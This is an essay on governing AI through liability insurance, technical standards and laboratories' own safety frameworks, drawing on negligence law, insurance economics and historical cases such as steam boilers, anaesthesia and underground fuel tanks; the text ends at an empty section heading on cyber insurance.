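# Insurance, technical standards and laboratory practices as ways to govern AI without legislation

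## What soft governance is and what gives it force

Soft governance steers what companies do through rules and incentives that no statute obliges them to follow. Hard governance works through legal duties. A legislature passes a statute, an agency may write regulations under it, and a court or an inspector can punish whoever disobeys. Legal scholars usually call the written part of soft governance "soft law". Marchant, in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as instruments that set "substantive expectations that are not directly enforceable by government", and his examples include private standards, codes of conduct and certification programmes. Usage varies, and *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021), a paper on auditing under the European Union's AI law, also counts subsidies and taxes as soft because they leave some flexibility. Insurance pricing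 has a similar effect, since a company may ignore the incentive and pay a higher price.

Most of what governments and companies have written about AI is soft. Carlos Gutierrez and Marchant counted 634 soft-law programmes for AI as of 2019, about 95 per cent of them from the preceding five years (cited in Hadfield and Clark, 2023, *Regulatory Markets*). The pattern has lasted. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorted the provisions of 101 documents and found 126 recommendations that nobody can enforce and 94 requirements worded as "must". Even most of those requirements were in documents without the force of law. A further 55 recommendations came from bodies with enforcement powers, and companies will read "should" more carefully if the body that wrote it could fine them.

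### Three tools and an example of each

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm done to others. Under a liability policy, a company pays the insurer a premium, and the insurer agrees to pay what the company comes to owe the people it harms, up to a ceiling called the policy limit. If a software firm pays $60,000 a year for a policy with a $5 million limit and a court orders it to pay an injured customer $8 million, the insurer pays $5 million and the firm pays the other $3 million. An exclusion is a clause that removes some kind of loss from the policy altogether. Before signing a policy, the insurer studies the risk and decides whether to cover it, on what terms and at what price. This process is called underwriting, and during it the insurer can ask for changes in how the customer works.

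In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, announced insurance for the actions of its AI voice agents, programs that talk to a business's customers and can carry out tasks for them (ElevenLabs, 2026). The cover depends on a certificate called AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). ElevenLabs reports that the agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 categories of risk to earn it. The testers based their scenarios on documented failures, including hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. No law required these tests, but ElevenLabs needed the certificate to get the insurance.

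A technical standard is a published, agreed specification of how to build, test or manage something. As Tomei, Jain and Franklin explain in *AI Governance through Markets* (2025), an audit is an outsider's examination of whether a company meets a standard or rule, and a successful audit often leads to certification, a formal statement that the company does. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues describe "frameworks" as looser guidance, often for a company's internal use. They say standards tend to be stricter and easier to audit, but concede that the line is blurry.

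A standard can gain force when buyers write it into their terms of purchase. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) does this for every supplier of AI systems. The supplier must declare each year that it meets Microsoft's data protection requirements, and must add independent proof for those that deal with AI. It can hire an outside assessor or submit a certificate under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI that the International Organization for Standardization issued in 2023. Microsoft's purchasing software checks that the supplier's status is green, meaning compliant, before an engagement can go ahead. If a supplier changes its profile and leaves the resulting tasks undone for 90 days, its status turns red and it may lose its account in Microsoft's payment system.

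The third tool is the safety practices that AI laboratories adopt for themselves. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an early example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy tied the release of a model to tests for dangerous capabilities and committed the company to hold a model back if the matching safeguards were not ready. Such documents are called frontier safety frameworks. The developer writes the rules without needing anyone outside the company to agree, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can rewrite the rules afterwards.

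### Negligence and the Hand formula

Six pressures can make a company keep to a voluntary rule when doing so costs money: liability, customers' contracts, the cost of capital, reputation, pressure from peers and the threat of legislation. Liability already applies to AI without any new statute. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls the advance regulation of foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other products run) "anemic", and argues that for the moment tort law, which covers compensation for injuries, will govern the frontier of AI. The central idea in tort law is negligence, which means a court considers both whether the defendant caused harm and whether it took reasonable precautions against it.

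What counts as reasonable? The best-known answer is that of a US appeals judge, Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a dispute about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor with a cargo of flour and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in her. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat. But the barge's attendant had gone ashore the evening before, nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and she sank. Hand reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge breaks away, the size L of the resulting loss, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

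B < P × L.

The January days were short and the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, so the danger was large enough to justify having someone aboard during working hours. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

The same reasoning applies to software. Suppose a shop lets an AI agent issue refunds, and in any year there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent fails in a way that costs customers $2 million. P × L is then $20,000. If a safeguard costing $8,000 a year would prevent the failure, a shop that goes without it is negligent. If the safeguard costs $30,000 a year, the shop can leave it out without being negligent.

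Real safeguards usually reduce a risk without removing it, so the proper comparison is between the cost of a further precaution and the harm it would prevent. Trout and colleagues describe the formula in these marginal terms. If the $8,000 safeguard would stop only one failure in four, it would save $5,000 a year on average, and going without it would no longer be careless.

Hand put no figures into his own formula. He used the algebra to bring the idea "into relief", and found that no general rule could settle when an attendant's absence made an owner liable. The figures are even harder to find for a new technology, because there is no long record of accidents from which to estimate P. Judges therefore look for other guides to what a careful company would have done. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, these include expert opinion, earlier cases and any failure to follow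 the industry's own safety standards. A standard can thus matter in court even if no statute mentions it, though a certificate alone will rarely decide the case.

Insurance depends on liability more than the other tools do. A company that expects no lawsuits has little reason to buy liability cover, and an insurer that expects no claims has little reason to care about the customer's safeguards. Once both expect them, the insurer has a financial stake in that $8,000 safeguard. The pressure can still weaken, because a company with cover may take less care (insurers call this moral hazard), and a company with few assets (lawyers call it judgment-proof) cannot pay a large award anyway.

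### The other pressures

Contracts are the main reason companies follow standards, as the Microsoft example shows, because a supplier that wants the order has to produce the certificate. Contracts also lead companies to buy insurance. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes one case. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers against copyright claims arising from its Copilot tools, and within months OpenAI, Adobe and others made similar promises. Smaller vendors could not credibly promise as much out of their own funds, so some bought insurance, which required them to adopt the safeguards insurers wanted. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC and Trout was a consultant to it, so they have a commercial interest in this account. It is still plausible, and it shows that competition mattered as well as contracts, since the other large sellers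 could hardly refuse to make the promise once one of them had.

Investors apply pressure through the cost of capital, the return they demand before they part with their money. Tomei and colleagues express the reasoning in a formula for the risk-adjusted value of an investment,

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X),

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the possible results spread, and λ is the investor's dislike of uncertainty. Take a project with an expected return of $10 million, a spread of $6 million and a λ of 0.5. It is worth $7 million to this investor. If audits and insurance halve the spread, the value rises to $8.5 million, so the investor should be willing to see the company spend up to $1.5 million on them.

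The pressure weakens when investors are excited. With λ at 0.1, the same improvement is worth only $300,000, and Tomei and colleagues think λ is low during surges of enthusiasm for AI. They also point out that E(X) includes the investor's own returns but not harm to everyone else, unless somebody deliberately adds it. A liability rule is one way to force its inclusion.

Laboratories' own safety practices rest mostly on reputation, peers and the threat of legislation. *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), lists reputation, public scrutiny and a company's internal governance as the normal supports for soft law. Laboratories have reason to care about each other's conduct because they partly share a reputation. Trout and colleagues compare their position with that of the nuclear power industry after the Three Mile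 Island accident in 1979, arguing that a similar AI disaster would hurt every frontier developer, including those uninvolved. It is unclear whether fear of such a disaster is strong enough to make rivals police one another.

The threat of legislation may lead a company to adopt a rule so that it can tell lawmakers they need not write one. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer on AI governance, reports that many organisations used their internal guidance in this way, and that critics found some voluntary codes tokenistic and largely rhetorical. Hadfield and Clark record that Google still maintained in 2019 that self-regulation and co-regulation had been "largely successful at curbing inopportune AI use". A company that adopts a rule to avoid legislation has less reason to keep it once legislation looks unlikely.

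A law already in force is a steadier source of pressure. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, but until formal standards are ready, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the first to sign.

### Why people reach for soft tools with AI

The usual reason for governing AI without legislation is speed. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) describes a "pacing problem", which arises when a technology affects society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the Act became law in 2024. Insurers can usually change a policy's terms every year, when it comes up for renewal. Technical standards can take longer.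 Work on the standards meant to fill in the Act's details began in May 2023 and was projected to finish in 2026.

Regulators also know less than the companies do. Hadfield and Clark use the term "technical deficit" to describe how legislatures and agencies struggle to turn a general aim, such as fair treatment of job applicants, into requirements that an engineer could test. Drug regulators can draw on a long tradition of trials and statistics to predict how a medicine will behave. A machine-learning model derives its own rules from data, its designers cannot foresee every use, and many of the methods for predicting its behaviour do not yet exist. This weakens the case for detailed statutes, but insurers and auditors have the same gap in their knowledge. Soft tools can at most provide customers who will pay for better tests.

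Soft governance can also avoid political deadlock, because a purchase contract needs only a buyer and a seller to agree on its terms, not a legislative majority. According to Hadfield and Clark, attempts at global rules tend to fail once they go beyond abstract principles, but Microsoft's supplier terms apply worldwide without a treaty.

### The objection that nobody elected the rule-makers

Private rule-makers answer to their owners, members or customers, but many of the questions they settle are not technical, such as how much public risk a faster product is worth, or how many qualified applicants a hiring system may wrongly reject and from which groups. Hadfield and Clark call the delegation of such choices to industry a "democratic deficit", because in a democracy voters can remove the people who make them. They propose that governments set the required outcomes, license private regulators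 that compete to achieve them, and require companies to buy the services of one. A licensed regulator of hiring software, for instance, would have to show that its methods prevented discrimination. Clark works for Anthropic, a company that such a system might well cover.

The objection is also about self-interest. AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, and insurance cover depends on certification under it, so the company gains when buyers and insurers prefer it to competing standards. Three contributors to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, including the lead author, work at AIUC. They disclose this conflict of interest in the section comparing AIUC-1 with its competitors.

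Trout and colleagues reply that insurers are better placed than most to balance the interests involved, because their customers will resist needless requirements but the insurers must pay when those customers injure somebody else. This depends on liability law, as Trout and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Insurers have a financial reason to protect the public only where a court would make their customers pay for the harm. Where no court would do so, or where the loss far exceeds the policy limit, the people at risk have no part in setting the requirements and no claim against anyone who does.

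## How insurance can make a company more careful

Insurance can make a company more careful than it would be without cover, because insurers inspect their customers, turn some away and charge others more. These practices can outweigh the moral hazard that many economists expected, in which a company has less reason to take care because it is insured.

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that whether insurers make a company more careful depends on how careful it was to begin with and how hard the insurer works. Trout works for the AI insurer AIUC, which stands to gain if people believe that insurance makes AI safer. He did the research before he joined, and AIUC did not fund it.

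### From efficient care to the net effect

Trout first imagines a world where companies have perfect information and no insurance, and courts work exactly as the law intends. In that world, a company takes every precaution that Hand's formula requires, a level of care economists call efficient.

Companies usually take too little care, for reasons that Trout calls distortions. A company may have too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause, its managers may be overconfident, or a rival may be about to overtake it. If the company then buys insurance, moral hazard can reduce its care further, and the higher the policy limit, the larger the possible drop. The insurer's efforts to prevent losses increase care. If they increase it by more than moral hazard reduced it, harm ends up lower than it would have been without insurance, which Trout calls a net regulatory effect.

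In an invented example, efficient care is 100, distortions reduce a company's care to 60, and buying cover reduces it further to 45. If the insurer's efforts then raise it to 75, insurance has made the company 15 points more careful. If they raise it only to 50, the company is 10 points less careful than it was uninsured. Nobody can measure care on such a scale, and Trout does not put figures on his model.

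The model does imply that insurance can make an industry safer only if companies were not already taking the efficient level of care. Trout finds the most room for improvement in rare accidents that cost more than $100 million and injure outsiders. A company whose product harms its customers loses sales, which gives it a reason to fix the fault, but injured outsiders can't put the same pressure on it by buying elsewhere.

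### A $1 billion firm and a $10 billion accident

Suppose a firm with $1 billion in assets runs a 1 per cent risk each year of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage to other people. A precaution costing $40 million a year would halve the risk. This would cut the expected harm from $100 million a year to $50 million, so the precaution would save society more than it costs. But the firm cannot lose more than its $1 billion, so halving the risk saves it only $5 million a year, and without insurance it would not take the precaution.

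Now suppose the firm has full cover from an insurer that can see whether the precaution is in place, and that the premium is fair, meaning equal to the expected loss with nothing added for costs or profit. The firm pays a premium of $100 million without the precaution and $50 million with it. The precaution costs $40 million and saves $50 million, so the firm takes it. The theory comes from Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000), which shows that compulsory full cover gives even a judgment-proof party the right incentive if insurers can observe care and link premiums to it, and if the party cannot escape being sued.

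If the insurer cannot see the precaution, insurance makes the firm less careful. The premium is $100 million whatever the firm does and the insurer pays for any accident, so the firm gains nothing by spending $40 million on the precaution. Its incentive to take care, worth $5 million before it bought insurance, falls to zero. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solutions to the Judgment-Proof Problem* (Shavell 2004) describes a further, smaller effect when cover is partial, which is that money spent on the premium is no longer at stake in an accident.

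If the policy's limit is low, even a well-informed insurer can't give the firm enough reason to take the precaution. With a limit of $300 million, the precaution lowers the fair premium from $3 million to $1.5 million, saving the firm $1.5 million. An accident would still wipe out the firm's own $1 billion, so the precaution is also worth the same $5 million to it as before. The total benefit is $6.5 million, far less than the precaution's $40 million cost. In this example, the limit would have to exceed $7 billion before the firm took the precaution. Trout puts the largest liability and property policies in the low billions, and the most that any company can assemble from several policies at about $20 billion.

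The firm also wouldn't buy full cover voluntarily. The fair premium is $100 million, but the firm's own expected loss is only $10 million. Even if it took the precaution, it would pay $90 million a year for the precaution and the premium together. Nine-tenths of the premium covers damage that would otherwise fall on the victims, and Shavell calls such cover "in a sense a private waste" for the buyer. Someone else, such as a customer, a lender or a legislature, has to insist on it, which is why many proposals for AI insurance would make it compulsory.

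An insurer that cannot see a company's precautions may still be able to see how much business the company does. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that even crude premiums rise with a company's size and the scale on which it deploys its systems. If the firm could halve its risk by halving its operations, it would save $50 million in premium, so it would have reason to drop that half if those operations earned less than the saving. This would reduce the firm's total risk without making its remaining business any safer.

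### What an insurer can do

Once an insurer has sold a policy, it pays out less if fewer accidents happen. An insurer that finds a cheap way to reduce risk can also charge less than its rivals and take their customers. Large companies often buy insurance partly for the advice that comes with it.

The simplest instrument is a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays itself. It works even if the insurer can't observe what precautions the customer takes. In an example from Shavell, a person faces a 10 per cent chance of having to pay $100,000 and can reduce it to 7 per cent by spending $1,000. With full cover, he has no financial reason to spend the money. With cover of only $60,000, he would have to pay the other $40,000 himself, so he takes the precaution because it saves him $1,200 on average and costs $1,000. The fair premium falls from $10,000 for full cover to $4,200.

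A deductible can undo moral hazard, but it cannot make a company more careful than it was before it bought insurance. If the insurer makes the $1 billion firm pay the first $1 billion of any loss, the firm's incentive to take care returns to $5 million, the same as without insurance.

Individually priced premiums can make a company more careful, as the full-cover example showed. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, whose article *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) makes the main case for insurers as regulators, compare such premiums to a tax on harm. In a condensed version for the Cato Institute, they say that a government usually requires a precaution of everybody or nobody, while an insurer can offer a discount and let each customer decide. Companies that can take the precaution cheaply will do so, and the others will pay the higher premium.

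Individual pricing also protects insurers against adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy the most cover when an insurer cannot tell which customers are riskier. Suppose two firms want full cover, and the careful one has expected losses of $50 million a year while the careless one has expected losses of $100 million. An insurer that cannot distinguish them has to charge each $75 million to break even. The careful firm finds this poor value and leaves, so the insurer must then charge the careless one $100 million. Inspecting both firms before the sale would have let the insurer charge each according to its own expected losses and keep both as customers.

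An inspection at the start of a policy shows little about what a company does six months later, so some insurers keep monitoring their customers. Car insurers use sensors that record how people drive, and cyber insurers scan their customers' networks for weaknesses. An insurer can also make a safeguard a condition of cover, or refuse to insure a company. How much this achieves depends on how badly the company needs the policy. ElevenLabs put its voice agents through thousands of tests because it wanted the insurance. The $1 billion firm would not spend $40 million on a precaution to obtain a $300 million policy with a fair premium of $3 million, unless a valuable contract depended on having the policy.

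It is cheaper to wait for a claim and then check whether the customer did what it promised, since most customers never have an accident. Shavell notes that the threat of refusing payment can give a company the proper incentive even if the insurer did not monitor it beforehand. But the company must have enough to lose. Suppose the $1 billion firm pays the careful firm's premium of $50 million but skips the precaution, saving $40 million. If the accident happens, the insurer refuses to pay and the firm loses everything. With a 1 per cent chance of an accident each year, however, its expected loss is only $10 million. A firm with $10 billion in assets would face an expected loss of $100 million, so it would take the precaution. An insurer whose customers have few assets therefore needs to check before the accident. Victims also need it to do so, because a refused claim leaves them with only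 whatever the firm has left.

Insurers can also pay for safety research and lobby for stricter laws. Both are useful where a precaution benefits people who do not pay for it. As Trout explains, a fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door, and an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood gains from this while the owner does not. US car insurers lobbied to make airbags compulsory for similar reasons.

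Insurers may not always want less risk. *The Dark Side of Insurance*, by Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat, argues that they have incentives to work together to increase it, for instance by lobbying against technology that would make people safer. An insurer that charges 10 per cent more than its expected losses earns $10 million when those losses are $100 million, but only $5 million if they halve. Other scholars dispute that insurers behave this way, and competition makes it difficult because any insurer could win customers by refusing to join in.

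### The distortions in frontier AI

The obvious reason AI developers might take too little care is that they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Trout tests this by asking which of them would be bankrupted by a $20 billion damages award, about the most insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would survive, since each had hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets, but many of the start-ups could well go bankrupt. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money from investors. His figures date from mid-2025, and start-ups' finances change too quickly for these conclusions to last.

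Trout concludes that thin assets are not the main problem among the largest developers, which surprised him because he had argued the opposite in earlier papers. But the conclusion depends on the $20 billion figure. Covid-19 cost the United States roughly $16 trillion by the estimate he cites, and the cost of a pandemic started with the help of AI could exceed any developer's assets. It would also exceed the coverage of any insurance policy, so ordinary insurance could do little to correct the incentive.

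He gives more weight to the race for market share. OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion or more on research and development in 2024, about one and a half times its revenue. Competition does encourage some safety work, because a chatbot that invents fewer facts wins customers, but preventing a catastrophe that may never happen doesn't attract them. A start-up that is running out of cash also has more to fear from falling behind than from a lawsuit it will probably never face.

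Trout supports his claim that developers neglect catastrophic risks with press reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's decision to disband its team on controlling superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This evidence fits his argument but does not measure how much care developers take or how much would be efficient.

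Premiums alone would not slow the race between AI developers. Trout argues that if an insurer charged each developer exactly its expected losses, developers would face the same choice between safety and speed as before. The insurer therefore has to require a minimum level of safety from every customer, which it can do because it has no stake in which of them wins.

A developer has less reason to pay for safety research when rivals can use the results. For example, a $100 million project might reduce the expected losses of five developers by $30 million each. No developer would pay for it alone, although the total saving would be $150 million. An insurer covering all five would have reason to pay if it could keep enough of the saving before competition forced premiums down. Trout expects insurers to support work on testing and controlling AI systems, but not speculative new ways of building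 AI, which would not reduce claims on products their customers already sell.

Founders' overconfidence adds to the danger. People who start technology companies tend to be optimists, and a race favours the most optimistic, because the developer willing to move fastest probably underestimates the risk most. Insurers have reasons to be more cautious. European Union rules require them to hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5 per cent confidence, so they must consider events that might happen once in 200 years.

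But insurers have little data on AI accidents either, and overconfident people buy less insurance than they should. Overconfidence could therefore produce the reverse of adverse selection, in which careful developers buy cover and insurers have no influence over the reckless ones, who go without it.

The last distortion is the expectation of a bailout, which Trout calls "charity hazard". A government cannot credibly promise to let an industry fail if the economy or national security depends on it, and developers who know this have less reason to prevent a disaster. It is unclear how much this affects AI. A serious accident might lead to a crackdown instead of a rescue, as accidents did in nuclear power, and fear of a crackdown encourages care. Trout also found, in what he calls a cursory look at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, that the government had given quite limited help to the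 companies responsible.

### The dispute over regulation by insurance

In a Cato Institute article, Ben-Shahar and Logue say they believe private insurers can sometimes regulate conduct better than governments do, mainly because of information and competition. An insurer that misjudges a risk loses money and may go out of business, whereas a government agency does not pay for the accidents that follow its mistakes. Insurers also make the law more definite because they can tell a company before an accident which safeguards they expect, while a court decides afterward whether the company took reasonable care.

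Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They accept that insurers act against moral hazard, but they object to calling this regulation, because the insurance created the moral hazard. On this view, an insurer that restores the $1 billion firm's incentive from zero to $5 million has only undone the effect of its own policy, and the public is no safer than if nobody had sold the policy. They argue that insurers face serious obstacles to making firms more careful than they would be without insurance.

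They make the same objection to deductibles, which they regard as an absence of insurance rather than a way of controlling the insured. Trout grants that they have a point but cites a large health insurance experiment to argue that even a small deductible can change behaviour considerably. This is a good reason to include deductibles in policies, but it does not answer the objection, because insured people who become less wasteful under a deductible may still be more wasteful than people without insurance.

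According to Trout, nobody disputes that insurance sometimes reduces harm, and even the sceptics accept that specialised insurers can be good at preventing losses. The two sides disagree about how often insurance reduces harm and under what conditions. The sceptics' case is strongest for a company that could pay for its own accidents and was already reasonably careful, because insurance leaves little room for improvement there and can easily make matters worse. Their case is weaker for a company like the $1 billion firm, which was neglecting a worthwhile precaution before it was insured.

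Whether insurance makes AI companies more careful depends heavily on what insurers can observe. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that encourage safety. Trout responds that an insurer can test a live AI system cheaply by attacking it, which nobody could do to a nuclear power station. But he shares the concern that AI changes so quickly that past losses may be a poor guide to future ones and few safeguards may stay useful for long.

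Even an insurer that sees everything its customers do may fail to make them more careful. It saves money when they owe less, and it can reduce what they owe by making their carelessness harder to prove. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The company then learns less about how to prevent the next attack. Trout considers this the most severe way in which regulation by insurance can fail, and he proposes changing the law so that developers must pay for certain catastrophes whether or not they were negligent. Hiding evidence of negligence would then save their insurers nothing.

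## What insurers achieved in other industries

Insurers have been inspecting, testing and pricing dangerous things for well over a century, so the theory can be checked against their record. Most of the evidence is historical, and it shows accidents becoming rarer after insurers took some sensible measure. Several other things changed in the same years, however, which makes the insurers' effect hard to isolate. Only a few economists have managed to compare similar customers under different insurance arrangements.

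### Steam boilers

In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,000 people. The following year the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in Connecticut, selling inspection and insurance together. Its engineers examined a boiler before the company would insure it, reinspected it at intervals and told the owner what to repair. Owners who ignored them could lose their insurance.

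Boilers were well suited to inspection by insurers because a trained inspector can find corrosion, a cracked plate or a jammed safety valve, and these faults are equally dangerous in any industry.

The company's inspections very probably prevented boiler explosions, since inspectors found defects and owners repaired them, but nobody can say how many. The company published lists of explosions, which became rare over the following century. But during that time steel also replaced wrought iron, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued a boiler code in 1915, and states and cities turned such rules into law. Comparing insured boilers with uninsured ones would not show the effect of inspections either, because a company that turns away dangerous boilers will have a better record even if its inspections change nothing.

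### Car design and car drivers

American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes new cars into barriers and publishes ratings. Buyers look at the ratings, which puts pressure on carmakers, rather than policyholders, and gives them a reason to redesign models that do badly. By its own figures, a driver in a car rated "good" in the Institute's original frontal test is 46 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than a driver in a car rated "poor".

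Carmakers sometimes improved only what the Institute tested. In 2012 the Institute added a crash test in which only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened that corner. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all earned "good" ratings on the driver's side. Only one did well enough to earn a "good" rating on the passenger's side. The Institute then began rating that side too.

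Trout says the ratings and the insurers' lobbying for airbags contributed to a 90 per cent fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. They can account for only part of that fall, because the Institute began publishing its crash ratings only in 1995, after roads, seat belts, emergency medicine and drink-driving laws had improved.

Insurance may also have made drivers less careful. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Cohen and Dehejia studied all the American states from 1970 to 1998. Because people may buy more insurance where the roads are dangerous, they focused on drivers who bought cover only because a new law compelled them. Such laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9 per cent. Each one-point fall in that share was associated with about 2 per cent more road deaths.

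This result is less certain than it sounds. The method infers the effect of insurance from the laws' effect on deaths, but when Cohen and Dehejia estimated the laws' effect directly, it was positive in some specifications and negative in others. They suggest that people who stay uninsured after it becomes illegal may drive more carefully, which would hide some of the harm done by the newly insured. *On the Road Again*, a later paper covering 1982 to 2006, supports their main result by linking increases in the minimum cover that states require to higher death rates.

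Cohen and Dehejia also estimate that no-fault laws, which limit an injured person's right to sue the driver responsible, raised deaths by about 6 per cent. But a review by the RAND Corporation, which Trout cites, found no conclusive evidence that no-fault laws increased accidents.

The crash ratings and the driver studies are compatible because insurers can learn from a crash test how a car will behave, but they ordinarily don't know how a policyholder drives. The result changes when they can monitor the driving. Trout describes research by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman on American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. Those who volunteered were already safer drivers, and they became 30 per cent safer when monitored.

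### Anaesthesia

In the early 1980s American anaesthetists paid high premiums for malpractice cover. No single hospital saw enough disasters to learn what caused them, but insurers had the evidence in their files. In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists persuaded several insurers to let anaesthetists review their files on closed claims for what it called the Closed Claims Project. The reviewers recorded what had gone wrong in each case and whether better monitoring would have prevented it.

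Many of the worst injuries came from breathing failures that nobody noticed in time, such as when a tube was placed in the gullet instead of the windpipe. These can be caught with a pulse oximeter, which clips to a finger and measures oxygen in the blood, or a capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath. The Society adopted its first monitoring standards in 1986 and included pulse oximetry in them from 1990. The 1986 standards followed rules at Harvard's teaching hospitals, which had also grown out of a review of malpractice claims. They were adopted too early to be based on the project's main results.

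In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that deaths from anaesthesia had fallen from about 2 in 10,000 in the early 1980s to about 1 in 200,000 or fewer. By the early 2000s anaesthetists paid less for insurance, after inflation, than in the mid-1980s. Trout and colleagues cite the anaesthesia safety project as a model for AI insurers because it reduced deaths and made insurance easier to get.

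The size of the fall is disputed, partly because researchers disagree about which deaths to blame on the anaesthetic. Robert Lagasse's 2002 review put the death rate nearer 1 in 13,000. It is also hard to show that the monitors caused the fall. In a trial reported in 1993, Moller and colleagues randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have a pulse oximeter or not. Staff with the device noticed far more episodes of low oxygen, but the two groups did not differ significantly in deaths or serious complications. Deaths were so rare that even a trial of this size could have missed a real benefit. Drugs, equipment and training improved in the same years, and malpractice premiums also depend on courts and on insurers' investment returns. The project did show doctors where to look for problems, which they could not have learned from their own hospitals' cases.

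### Underground fuel tanks

Filling stations offer the best comparison. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks, with at least $1 million of cover for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to provide the cover. Owners in such funds typically paid $100 a year per tank, whatever its condition, and a fuel tax supplied most of the money. By the mid-1990s claims had left the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and required tank owners to buy private insurance from July 1995.

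Private insurers charged according to risk. One large insurer's basic rates ran from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and a leak added 10 to 20 per cent to later premiums. Another insurer refused to cover bare-steel systems from 1975 that had no corrosion protection.

These prices were large enough to change an owner's decision. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) consider a station with three single-walled tanks, each 25 years old. If the owner replaces them this year instead of next, the premium falls by about $3,300. Paying for the replacement a year early costs about $2,700 in interest and similar costs, so replacing them now is cheaper. An owner covered by a state fund faces the same cost but saves nothing on the premium.

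Yin and colleagues then compared leaks before and after the change. The figures are yearly averages per 100 facilities.

| State | Arrangement after 1995 | Leaks, 1990–94 | Leaks, 1996–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 |

Leaks fell everywhere, because federal rules required better tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's annual rate fell by about 1.5 leaks per 100 facilities more than Illinois's did. Michigan had about 26,000 facilities, so this comes to about 400 fewer leaks a year, or more than 3,000 over eight years. Cleaning up a leak cost $125,000 on average, so Michigan avoided about $400 million in costs.

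Many stations closed, but at almost the same rate in both states, so the number of closures probably doesn't explain the difference. Yin and colleagues think it unlikely that privately insured owners hid leaks to keep their premiums down, since the fine for not reporting was $11,000 a day and anyone buying the site would test the soil. About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout, and the other half from owners shutting the most leak-prone stations sooner. A stronger objection is that Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, which left it more room to improve under any system. However, its leak rate also fell further in proportion, by 61 per cent against 46 per cent in Illinois. The evidence for the change still comes from only one state, and Yin and colleagues ask for the test to be repeated in the nine states that later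 closed their funds.

The study also compares insurance priced by risk with insurance at a flat price, whereas advocates of insurance usually want to know how it compares with no insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz could accept every figure and reply that Michigan's insurers removed a moral hazard that the state fund had created. There is a plausible separate argument for a net regulatory effect. Many filling stations are small businesses that could not pay the damages from a serious leak. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that fines have little effect on such firms and that the firms ignore rules about managing the risk. Insurance affects them before an accident, through the premium.

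Results for other kinds of pollution are mixed. In the studies that Trout collects, insurance against frequent, minor pollution had a weak effect or made it worse, while insurance against rare, severe pollution seems to have reduced it. Even in Michigan, the pressure began with a federal rule, without which many owners would presumably have bought no insurance.

### The promise of cyber insurance

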